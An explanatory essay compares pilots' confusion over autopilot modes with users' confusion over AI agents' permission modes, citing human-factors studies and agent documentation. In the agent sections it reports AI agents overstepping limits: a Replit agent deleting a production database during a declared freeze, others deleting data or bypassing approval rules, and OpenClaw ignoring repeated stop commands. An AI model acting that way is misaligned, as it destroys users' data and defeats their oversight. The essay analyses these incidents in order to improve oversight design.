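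| State | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | The aircraft gets close enough to 9,000 feet | Capture: it begins to level off |
| Climb | The pilot selects an altitude below the aircraft | It climbs on with no target |
| Capture | The aircraft reaches 9,000 feet | Hold: it flies level |
| Capture | The pilot selects an altitude below the point where capture began | It climbs on with no target |
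| Capture | The pilot selects an altitude above the point where capture began | It flies to the new altitude and levels off there |

Suppose capture began at 7,000 feet and the aircraft is now at 8,500. If the pilot selects 8,000, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot selects 6,000, it keeps climbing indefinitely at its current rate. The crew in the incident did the equivalent of selecting 6,000, and did it late in the capture, when the climb was already gentle, which made the failure hard to feel.

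Many pilots could easily think of climb and capture as a single state, "going up to 9,000". A pilot with this model cannot predict what will happen if they select 8,000 feet while climbing through 8,500. If capture has begun, the aircraft will descend to 8,000. If it has not, as in a slower climb where capture begins only at 8,700, the aircraft will keep climbing with no target altitude. Because the same action at the same altitude can have opposite results, the autopilot will seem to behave at random, although every response follows a fixed rule.

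Separating the two states solves only part of the problem, because a pilot who knows that the aircraft is in capture must also know where capture began. That point moves. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, give the condition that triggers capture, which for a steady climb comes down to

d = v² / 2a

where d is the distance below the target at which capture begins, v is the vertical speed and a is the acceleration with which the autopilot levels the aircraft off. The formula for a car's braking distance has the same form. If a is 0.05 g (an assumed value), an aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet a minute begins capture about 540 feet below its target. At 5,000 feet a minute, it begins about 2,160 feet below. Rushby, who modelled this autopilot separately, found it necessary to include more of the aircraft's physical motion than in earlier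 analyses of other autopilots.

A similar transition contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. According to Sarter and Woods, the aircraft was within 200 feet of its selected altitude, and so in the equivalent of capture, when the pilot selected a lower one. On that aircraft, this activated "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose, regardless of any altitude limits the crew have programmed. Pilots can also enter this mode deliberately by pulling a knob, but this pilot probably expected no mode change and so had little reason to check for one. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

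### When a mental model is too coarse

A mental model that included every state of an autopilot would be useless in flight, so every practical model merges some states. Degani and colleagues offer a way to decide which states a person can safely merge for a given task.

Degani and Heymann imagine a machine with one button. Pressing it always takes the machine to the same final state, but a condition determines which of two routes it takes. If only the final state matters, "press the button and it gets there" is an adequate model, although it leaves out nearly everything about the machine. If one route is dangerous, however, this model is too coarse, because the operator also has to know about the condition. Their example is a route that deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, while it is still in the air. If another condition only determines whether the machine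 makes a harmless detour, the operator can ignore it in both cases.

A mental model is too coarse when it treats states as one even though the same action has different results in them and the difference matters for the task. A pilot who treats the climb and capture modes as one has an adequate model for any flight on which the target altitude does not change, but the model fails when an air traffic controller changes that altitude near the top of the climb.

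The framework treats the display separately from the model. To predict what the automation will do, a pilot must both know which conditions matter and be able to see whether they hold. In the altitude-capture case, pilots lacked both. Degani and Heymann did not find the rule in the manual or in the pilots' training. Teaching it would not have been enough, because the cockpit does not show the altitude at which capture began. To find it, a pilot would have to watch for the automatic mode change, read the moving altitude scale at that instant and remember the number. They conclude that only a different display or autopilot can remove the problem.

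Knowing that you can't predict a system is useful if it makes you check, so the rule would help pilots even if it didn't let them predict the aircraft reliably. A pilot who knew that the aircraft might keep climbing after a late change could watch the altimeter for the next half minute, which is all the crew at 26,500 feet needed to do.

A more serious limit is that the framework requires a machine whose states can all be listed and whose responses are consistent, which is true of an autopilot but not of a language model. The test for coarseness still applies to language models, since it requires only knowing which differences matter for the task.

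### What pilots know when someone asks

To find out how common such gaps in knowledge were, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers designed the flight around problems they had found through their survey and training observations, so every pilot faced situations that most would seldom meet in service. At quiet moments, they also asked the pilots what they expected the automation to do.

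Fewer than 30% of the pilots had difficulty with the routine tasks the researchers listed, such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern and setting up an instrument approach. More than 70% showed deficiencies in seven other tasks, most of which involved predicting or explaining what the automation would do.

One of these was the low-speed aborted take-off that Javaux later analysed, here at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which would otherwise push the thrust levers forward again. Of these 16, 13 did not understand how the autothrottle controls the engines during take-off, and the other three understood but had not applied what they knew. Four pilots gave the right answer, but one of them thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

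The pilots described this manoeuvre rather than performing it, and they might have done better or worse if they had flown it. They had no time pressure, but they also couldn't feel the levers moving under their hands. Two said they would hold the levers back "just in case", which might have worked.

In another test, the autopilot had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid a collision. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the mode. Seven knew none, and another seven gave at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six thought that pressing the approach button a second time would switch the mode off, as it would on many devices. Each failed attempt would leave less time to avoid the other aircraft.

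The researchers also simulated the loss of the glideslope beam during the final descent. The related symbols vanished from the main display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. People are bad at noticing when something disappears. About half of the pilots did not know how the loss would affect the automation, so even noticing it promptly would have been of limited use to them.

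Experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. They were also much less likely to enter a new target and then forget to engage a mode that would fly to it. Two of the 14 experienced pilots did this at least once, compared with five of the six trainees. Practice apparently helped pilots learn the steps more than the structure behind them, but the study had only six trainees, so it could have missed other fairly large differences.

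Several pilots had not suspected that these gaps existed. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods take such remarks, and their contrast with pilots' milder survey answers, as signs of overconfidence. The remark is more direct evidence than the contrast, which is weak because it compares general survey statements with performance in situations the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

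*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, a later study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, surveyed far more pilots. It asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working system had surprised its crew, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. Each pilot received three of five scenarios and listed as many possible causes as they could. An explanation counted as appropriate if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not say how that cause led to the event.

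| What the aircraft did | Pilots giving only appropriate explanations | Pilots giving none |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam marking the runway's centre line after a sharp turn | 83% | 9% |
| Climbed on after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% | 42% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off, although the pilot had selected a turn | 48% | 32% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% | 58% |
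| Missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

The remaining pilots gave a mixture. (The abstract's range of 19% to 86% seems to consist of raw counts.)

Mauro and colleagues attribute the pattern to the complexity of the automation. The first scenario was easy because a pilot flying by hand would overshoot the beam for the same reasons, such as too sharp an angle or too much speed. The next two involve rules with no counterpart in manual flying. In the last two, the result depends on stored data and calculations in the flight computer that the pilot cannot see. This explanation is plausible, but five scenarios can't separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences, such as how visible the relevant information is. The first scenario suggests that people best understand the automation problems they could also run into when doing the task themselves. If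 so, a system that works differently from a person would be harder to supervise.

The second row is the altitude-capture case again. Half of the pilots could explain it, although Degani and Heymann called the rule practically unknown. Both findings can be true, because a person can explain a surprise acceptably and still have too coarse a model to predict the next one. Mauro and colleagues' own explanation is that the system had entered capture mode and no longer responded to new inputs. That accounts for the event, but a pilot who relied on it with the autopilot Degani and Heymann studied would wrongly expect the aircraft to ignore a change from 9,000 to 8,000 feet. Pilots answering the questionnaire also knew that something odd had happened and had time to think about it, and a crew in flight may have neither advantage.

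Pilots' performance was not significantly related to their rank, years of flying, total hours or recent hours, even though captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and first officers 2,418. It was not significantly related to experience with automation either, and if anything, pilots with more of that experience did slightly worse. Where pilots had learned about automation also made no difference. Yet only eight of them rated their own knowledge of it as small or very small. Pilots who considered the flight computer more predictable did explain the events better, perhaps because understanding a system makes it seem predictable.

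### Where pilots look

Even an adequate mental model is of little use to a pilot who does not notice that the mode has changed. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois of why pilots miss such changes. Two possible reasons were that they scan their instruments poorly and that they do not know what to expect. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. Changes of runway, route and altitude forced them to restore modes that the automation had dropped. Three times, the researchers made the mode display show a false change to see whether the pilots would notice. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

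In the recordings, pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. At other times they saw the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed this partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding and partly to displays that made the automation hard to follow.

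It makes sense for pilots to concentrate on speed and altitude, which matter most for safety and eventually show the effects of any mode, but those effects appear late. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent, and seldom from the mode display. The crew may then have too little time to recover. In the incident at 26,500 feet, the climb was so slow that even the aircraft's behaviour gave little sign of the problem.

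Mumaw argues that pilots use what they know to decide where to look. A pilot who expects the autopilot to enter capture at about this point will glance at the mode display, while one who doesn't expect it will keep watching the altitude. Sarter and Woods similarly argue that pilots have to anticipate when to check the modes, because the modes rarely change during long stretches of flight and pilots don't watch them continuously. If so, a good mental model helps a person both know when to check the display and understand what it means. This is still an inference, however, because neither study taught some pilots more than others and compared where they looked.

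It would also explain why the final approach is so troublesome, since several mode changes can happen in a short time, just when the crew are busiest with other tasks. Woods and Sarter describe a general trap of this kind, in which automation needs the most attention when people have the least to spare.

### A system the pilots had not heard of

The crew of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, did not know about the software that was pushing their aircraft's nose down. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, examines this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which made the MAX handle like the earlier model on which its certification was based. MCAS could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

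The autopilot and other systems could also move the stabiliser. If one of them failed and forced the nose down, the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column, which triggered a switch at the column's base that cut off the motor. The designers had disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active, since MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop a nose-down movement from the autopilot but not one from MCAS, and a pilot who could not tell which system was responsible could not predict the result. Barshi and colleagues describe the aircraft as appearing non-deterministic to the pilot while being completely predictable to its designers. The merged climb and capture states produce the same effect.

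The crew were confused before MCAS did anything. As the aircraft left the runway, false data from a left-side sensor set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking. Other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed, but not which side was right. The crew then retracted the flaps, an ordinary step after take-off, which armed MCAS. This was an extreme case of an indirect mode transition, because the crew had never heard of the mode.

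The captain countered each push from MCAS with the trim switch on his control column and kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations. He did not know what he was responding to, and he handed over to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The cockpit recording contains no mention of it. The first officer did not counter MCAS strongly enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the captain may not have been fully conscious of his own response, though this is a reconstruction from a transcript.

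Knowing about MCAS might not have been enough for the crew. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed the following March, had supposedly learned about it and refreshed their training in how to disable it. Barshi and colleagues also stress that fear and a constant, noisy warning affect working memory, making it hard to reason through a complex problem.

### Disagreement over the causes

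One explanation of automation surprise is that the individual pilot had a faulty mental model or did not check the display, which suggests more training and vigilance as remedies. Another is the sensemaking account, in which people continually build a picture of what is going on from the cues they have, act on it, and revise it when something no longer fits. On this account, understanding depends on the crew, displays and automation together, and a surprise occurs when the aircraft's behaviour does not match the picture, which may happen to a competent pilot who has not been careless.

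Woods and Sarter lean towards the second view. They describe surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, and sharply criticise some designers for replying that the system had "performed as designed" and blaming erratic human behaviour. They also warn that reviewers who know how an accident ended can see which piece of information was critical, and then wonder how the crew could have missed it. According to the accident analyses they cite, human performance contributes to some 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps. They see this figure as a reason to study how people and technology work together, not as proof that the people are at fault.

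In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker used a field survey in aviation to compare a model based on individual cognition, which judges pilots against a norm, with a sensemaking model, which treats cognition as distributed. The data fitted the sensemaking model well. De Boer and Dekker consider the choice of model practically important because it determines what the industry should do to make surprises rarer.

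This evidence is useful because most arguments on the subject rest on accidents or simulators, but it is not conclusive. A good fit for one model does not rule out the other, and the two overlap, because anyone making sense of a cockpit has to draw on what they know about it. Surveys can also mislead here, because a pilot who never found out that their mental model was wrong will sincerely report that the automation misbehaved.

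Surprises are too common to blame on a few weak pilots. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found an average of about three surprises per pilot per year. Most did no harm, and fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. These figures fit the sensemaking account, in which surprise is a normal part of working with complex automation, but they fit equally well with the widespread gaps in knowledge that Mauro and colleagues found.

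Degani's framework divides the question better by considering each surprise separately. The test is whether a pilot with complete knowledge of the system would have predicted its behavior from the cockpit displays alone. For the take-off aborted at 40 knots, such a pilot would have, because the airspeed is displayed and a pilot who knows the rule can work out that the autothrottle needs disconnecting. The 13 pilots who did not understand the autothrottle therefore lacked knowledge that an explanation could have given them. For the aircraft that climbed past its target, even complete knowledge would not have been enough, because the altitude that determined its behavior was not displayed. The 737 MAX is harder to classify. A calm pilot who knew about MCAS might have identified it from the fact that pulling back had no effect, but the Lion Air crew did not know about it and were not calm.

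Explaining how a system works can therefore prevent only some surprises, depending on what the person can see at the time. If the display does not show the fact that determines what the system will do, an explanation can at most help people recognize when to be suspicious.

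## How users lose track of what an AI agent is allowed to do

People who use AI agents can lose track of what the agent is allowed to do without asking them, much as pilots can lose track of what their autopilot is doing. Depending on its settings, an agent might send an email at once, ask first or refuse. The user may have chosen those settings weeks ago, changed them by accident or never seen them. A user who is wrong about the settings may wait for an approval request that never comes.

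### The modes of current agents

What an agent is allowed to do depends mainly on whether it is planning or acting, whether it asks before each action, and which tools and accounts it can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a planning mode. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the proposal. In Manual mode, the agent can act but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. The "bypass permissions" mode removes nearly all checks.

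Claude Cowork uses the same technology for office work and everyday tasks. It has three modes, and users can also set a permission for each tool that connects it to an outside service, such as the tool that sends email. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives the combined effect:

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually with no automated check | Runs |
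| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless an automated check flags a risk | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Users can't reliably predict these results from the labels. A tool marked "Needs approval" reliably waits for the user's approval only in Manual mode, and even in that mode, a tool marked "Always allow" runs without asking.

ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps range from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions". Users who choose the low-risk setting have to guess which actions it covers, because OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives only examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something.

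ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, have separate modes that govern what they may do on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") distinguishes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, from approvals, which determine when it pauses. In "Ask for approval" mode, Codex edits files in the current workspace and runs routine commands without asking, but asks before using the internet or leaving the workspace. A user coming from Claude Code, which asks before most edits in Manual mode, could easily expect "Ask for approval" to work the same way.

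Even within a single product, the same name can cover different permissions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of Claude's browser side panel, both with a mode called "Manually approve". In the older panel, Claude proposes a plan and, once the user approves it, works independently within it except for sensitive actions. In the newer one, Claude asks before each action instead of proposing a plan. Zapier complains of a similar problem with ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks. The desktop version can work on local files and control the computer, while the web and mobile versions run on OpenAI's servers and cannot log in to websites or make payments.

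A mode may also change behavior that its name does not suggest. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. If a shopping agent worked the same way, a buyer who switched modes to avoid approving every page might also not be asked, "Do you live in Washington?"

### Changes that are easy to miss

Some of these settings change as a side effect of something else, much as an autopilot changes mode when the aircraft nears its target altitude. For example, when Claude Code presents a plan, one possible answer is "Yes, and use auto mode". The label is clear enough, but a user who is judging the plan may not notice that this answer also determines how closely they will supervise the work.

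Auto mode also pauses if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for permission, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Someone who looks at the screen during the pause could reasonably conclude that the agent will ask next time too.

Approvals can last longer than users intend. When ChatGPT asks about a single action, the user can choose "Allow low-risk actions", which approves that action and future low-risk ones through the same account. In Claude in Chrome, a user can permit all ordinary actions on a website, and this permission lasts until they revoke it in the extension's settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions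 to the computer.

The company may also change the default mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans, and in late October it began doing the same in most of its other apps. Users who had chosen a mode themselves generally kept it, but those who were just used to being asked for approval had to notice the change.

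Instructions can also disappear when a conversation grows too long for the model and the software condenses the earlier part, a process called compaction. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model treats an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block deployment. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation before each check, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes the message.

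Users can also lose track of permissions when an agent passes parts of a task to subagents, as both Claude Code and ChatGPT Work can. In Claude Code's auto mode, subagents follow the main session's rules, and the software ignores any permission mode the user has set for a particular subagent. A programmer who configured a subagent to ask before acting will therefore not get the requests they expect.

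At other times, users may think they have changed something when they haven't. Lowering an app's permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the account or revoke access the user has already granted. On Anthropic's business plans, changing Cowork's network settings does not affect a session that is already running.

The display can also be wrong. Programmers can use a phone to follow a Claude Code session running on their computer, but the phone does not show the change if they use the computer to switch the session to "bypass permissions", the least restricted mode.

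### One example, step by step

Suppose a tenant on one of Anthropic's individual plans uses Cowork to handle his email. The settings in this example work as Anthropic describes them, assuming that his email service does not mark the sending tool as destructive.

| What happens | What he believes | What is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In September, he asks Claude to answer a plumber. He has never chosen a mode, and the default is Manual. The sending tool has the setting "Needs approval". | Claude will ask before sending. | Claude will ask before sending. |
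| 2. In November, he starts a new task. The default is now Auto. | Claude will ask before sending. | Claude will send without asking unless the automated check flags a risk. |
| 3. He finds a message in his sent folder that he never approved, and changes the tool to "Always ask". | Claude will ask every time. | Claude will ask every time. |
| 4. On his phone, he chooses "Always allow" so that Claude can send his sister a recipe. | Claude may email his sister. | Claude may email anyone, without asking and without the automated check. |
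| 5. He gives Claude a dispute with his landlord to work on and types, "Don't send him anything until I've read it." | Nothing can go out. | Claude has a request to follow, but no setting would stop the email. |
| 6. To be safe, he switches to Manual mode. | Claude will ask before sending. | "Always allow" still applies, so Claude can send without asking. |

Claude would probably do as he asks in step 5, because the instruction is short and clear. If it did not, nothing else would stop the email from being sent, and the precaution he takes in step 6 makes no difference. His mental model, "Manual means that it asks", is too coarse in Degani's sense, because it leaves out the tool's own permission. He would not discover this from the mode selector, because it shows the mode correctly and the tool's permission is on a separate settings page.

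A mistake about the mode does not always make the user less safe. In Anthropic's own tests, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so the tenant may lose little protection against serious harm in step 2. But Anthropic describes the check as screening for dangers such as data theft and malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so it may not stop a polite email that concedes the landlord's point.

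The documentation shows only that such mistakes are possible. To find out how common they are, someone would have to interrupt users in the middle of a task and ask what the agent may do next, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots in a simulator.

### A code freeze in words

In July 2025, a company founder using Replit's coding agent had declared a freeze on code and actions. The agent still ran destructive commands on a live system and deleted the company's production database, which held the data its service depended on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), drawing on press reports and a public incident repository, adds that the founder had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything and learned of the deletion only afterwards.

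The agent then reported that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent produced this statement after the event, so it does not establish whether the agent had lost track of the instruction, misunderstood it or prioritised something else.

The code freeze in this case was a typed instruction, although the term sounds like a mode. In some companies it is one, and the software rejects any change until someone lifts the freeze. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against its other instructions. An enforced freeze would have removed the agent's access to the live database, so the command would have failed whatever the agent decided.

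Claude Code offers both kinds of limit. A "deny rule" blocks the actions it names in every mode, and Anthropic recommends one to users who need a guarantee. A restriction the user types is weaker, although in auto mode a second model also tries to enforce it. Plan mode can be either kind. Normally the software blocks edits during planning, but in sessions where "bypass permissions" is available, Claude has only an instruction not to edit, and any edit it attempts goes through. To tell the two kinds apart, a user can ask what would happen if the agent tried the forbidden action anyway.

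Even an enforced limit helps only if it covers what the user thinks it covers. In another of the incidents, an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a firm's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access key that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. At Amazon, an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve a production change. The resulting outage lasted about 13 hours. In Cowork, "Always ask" covers only the tool the user chooses, and Claude may be able to get the same information through a different one.

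### What the incident record shows

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public repositories and sorted them into 12 types of failure, with some freedom for an incident to count as more than one type. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched.

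The most common type was the boundary violation, with 261 incidents, in which a system does more than its user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Boundary violations made up 38% of both high-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents. By contrast, a person could see the failure but had no chance to stop it in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and only 1% of low-autonomy ones. Permissions had spread beyond their original purpose in 12% of high-autonomy incidents and 4% of low-autonomy ones.

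The researchers draw no conclusions from such differences, because the repositories contain only what journalists and others chose to report. Severe cases are probably over-represented, and unnoticed failures are mostly missing. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

Their main argument is that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model inside it. For example, an agent that could only report would have answered the same request for eggs with a list of prices. They also argue that reducing an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but doesn't eliminate any type of failure, since all 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy. That evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, they derived the types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

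How often a wrong mental model was to blame cannot be determined from incident reports. Whether an action counts as a boundary violation depends on what the user thought they had delegated, and the reports rarely include enough detail about the interaction to establish that.

### Delegation regret

People can also object to what an agent did even when the result was good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, change files and send messages from the user's computer. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like it. After each task, the students rated OpenClaw on several scales from 1 to 5.

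| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a concern. One admitted telling it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that the work was competent, but regrets that it acted without permission. In an automation surprise, by contrast, the user wonders what happened or why. The two can overlap,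 as when eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a new file.

The researchers think students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply because the stakes were high. A mistake in the assignment check could have lowered a student's grade, yet students trusted the agent with that task almost as much as with finding a deadline. They could verify its answer before submitting anything. This explanation is plausible, but the email task also received the lowest rating for success, so poorer output may account for some of the lost trust. In addition, every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the only task in which the agent contacted another person.

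The study measured students' attitudes. The researchers did not plant mistakes in the email and count how many the students caught, so a strong wish to be asked for approval does not show that students would use it well. People who want to be asked may still say yes almost automatically. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the permission requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness, but it suggests that a better-designed request could get more attention.

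Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be at least as cautious as the students in their study. Hoefer's calendar study gives some reason to doubt this, because the computer science students in it were the most cautious.

### How far the cockpit comparison holds

Cockpit research describes well how a setting can change without a direct command and leave a person expecting the wrong thing, but it fits AI agents less well in other respects. Pilots of one aircraft type use much the same modes on every flight, while companies rename an agent's modes, add new ones and change its defaults within months. Rules also differ between products. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before creating, changing, sending or deleting anything in an outside system, which is closer to Cowork's Manual mode than to its Auto mode.

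At any given moment, though, most of an agent's permission system is ordinary software with fixed rules. Someone could list these rules, as Javaux did for the 737. For Cowork's connected tools, they fit into a table with 12 cells, far fewer than the rules he had to list. Agents may therefore be easier to understand than autopilots in this respect, even though nobody can list the rules of the language model inside. Auto mode is an exception, because a model's judgement determines which actions go ahead.

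Pilots also have a standard mode display and formal training, yet they often missed mode changes. Agent users have only a label whose position and wording vary by product and device, so they are unlikely to keep better track than pilots did.

Unlike an autopilot, an agent can answer questions, but it may be wrong about its own permissions. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. In Claude Code, asking the agent in the chat to change its permission mode has no effect, so a user who does this may be mistaken about which mode is on. Questions about the task are more useful because the user can check the answers. If the agent says which ticket type it chose, the user can look in the basket.

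Agents also often leave more time for review than aircraft do. A draft email can usually wait all evening without harm, while an aircraft keeps flying as its crew work out what is happening. Users lose that extra time when the agent does not stop to ask. Cowork keeps working after the user closes the laptop, and nine seconds is too short for anyone to read a command and object.

Stopping an agent can also be harder than switching off an autopilot. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on keeping AI systems under control, saw the agent OpenClaw start deleting her email and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. It kept going until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

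## When learning how a system works helps its user

Pilots and agent users who misjudge their systems often have gaps in their mental models, but that does not prove that filling the gaps would help them. To test whether such knowledge helps, researchers since the early 1980s have taught some people how a system works and compared their results with those of people who were not taught. The teaching has often helped.

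One reason to teach users a simplified causal model of a system is that instructions cover only the situations their writer foresaw, and people forget parts of them. Someone who knows what causes what can work out a missing step, reconstruct a forgotten one and see when a step is unnecessary. This understanding should matter more for an AI agent than for a machine with fixed controls, because nobody can write a procedure for every website an agent might open.

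### The phaser bank

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, built a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for the panel, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of them, the rote group, learned the procedures only as sequences of actions. The other half first learned that the panel fired the "phaser bank", an energy weapon on the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. They read an explanation, studied a block diagram and had to pass a quiz before learning the procedures.

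In the diagram, power flows from the ship through an energy booster into a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The selector connects one of them to the phaser bank, and each has its own firing button. Lights show whether the booster and the main accumulator are working, but the secondary accumulator has no light. If the booster's light stays off when the power is on, no setting of the other controls can fire the phasers. Kieras and Bovair still included setting the selector and pressing a firing button in the procedure everyone learned for this fault, to see who would leave out the useless steps.

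| | Rote group | Group taught the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Errors per procedure during teaching | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

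The lesson took about 19 minutes but saved only about 13 minutes of training on these ten procedures. Its main benefit was that people could improve on the procedures they had learned. A week later, without being asked to look for shortcuts, they found them three times as often as the rote group.

In a second experiment, ten people received no procedures and had to work out how to fire the phasers (make the light flash) while thinking aloud. The five who had learned the model all began with the main accumulator and succeeded in an average of 7.4 actions, close to the minimum of seven. Four of the five in the rote group first found the secondary accumulator's procedure, which requires only five actions, but they took an average of 26. On their first run through the malfunctions, the rote group tried about 23 actions per situation and the model group about nine. By their third run, the rote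 group needed only about eight.

Practice therefore brought the rote group to the same level, but only after many failed attempts. Those failures had no consequences on a laboratory panel, but each failed attempt with an agent that can make payments and send messages may do serious harm.

The rote group also found the panel harder to understand. Some called it "totally random", and others suspected the experimenters were "changing the rules". Pilots who think of two autopilot modes as one have much the same experience.

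### Which knowledge helped

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps users only if they can use that knowledge to infer what to do. The knowledge can be superficial and incomplete and still help. Users do not need it when the procedures are simple or well practised, which is why people can make telephone calls without knowing anything about the telephone network.

The original lesson had mixed a familiar story, general principles and the specific connections between parts. Kieras (1984) separated these in an experiment with 30 people, reported in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. Some learned which control affected which component and how power flowed between them, either with the *Star Trek* story or with neutral names such as "pulser". Others read an equally long account of the weapon's imaginary physics that did not mention the controls.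 The rest learned nothing about how the device worked.

People who knew the specific connections needed an average of 6.3 actions per situation, with or without the story. Those who had read only the physics needed 17.7, and those who had read nothing needed 24.3. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but with five people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

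Many popular explanations of AI resemble the physics lesson. A ticket buyer may learn that a language model has billions of parameters and predicts the next word, and still have no reason to mention where she lives. The sentence "Where your request leaves a choice open, the agent usually keeps the website's default" is more like the block diagram, because it connects the wording of her request, which she controls, to what happens on the page. If Kieras's result carries over to agents, a short account of such connections should help users more than a long introduction to the technology.

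Both phaser-bank studies measured how well people operated the device. They included malfunctions, but participants didn't have to work to notice them, because the light either flashed or didn't. At most, the studies tested whether people could diagnose and work around an obvious failure.

### Where the model did not help

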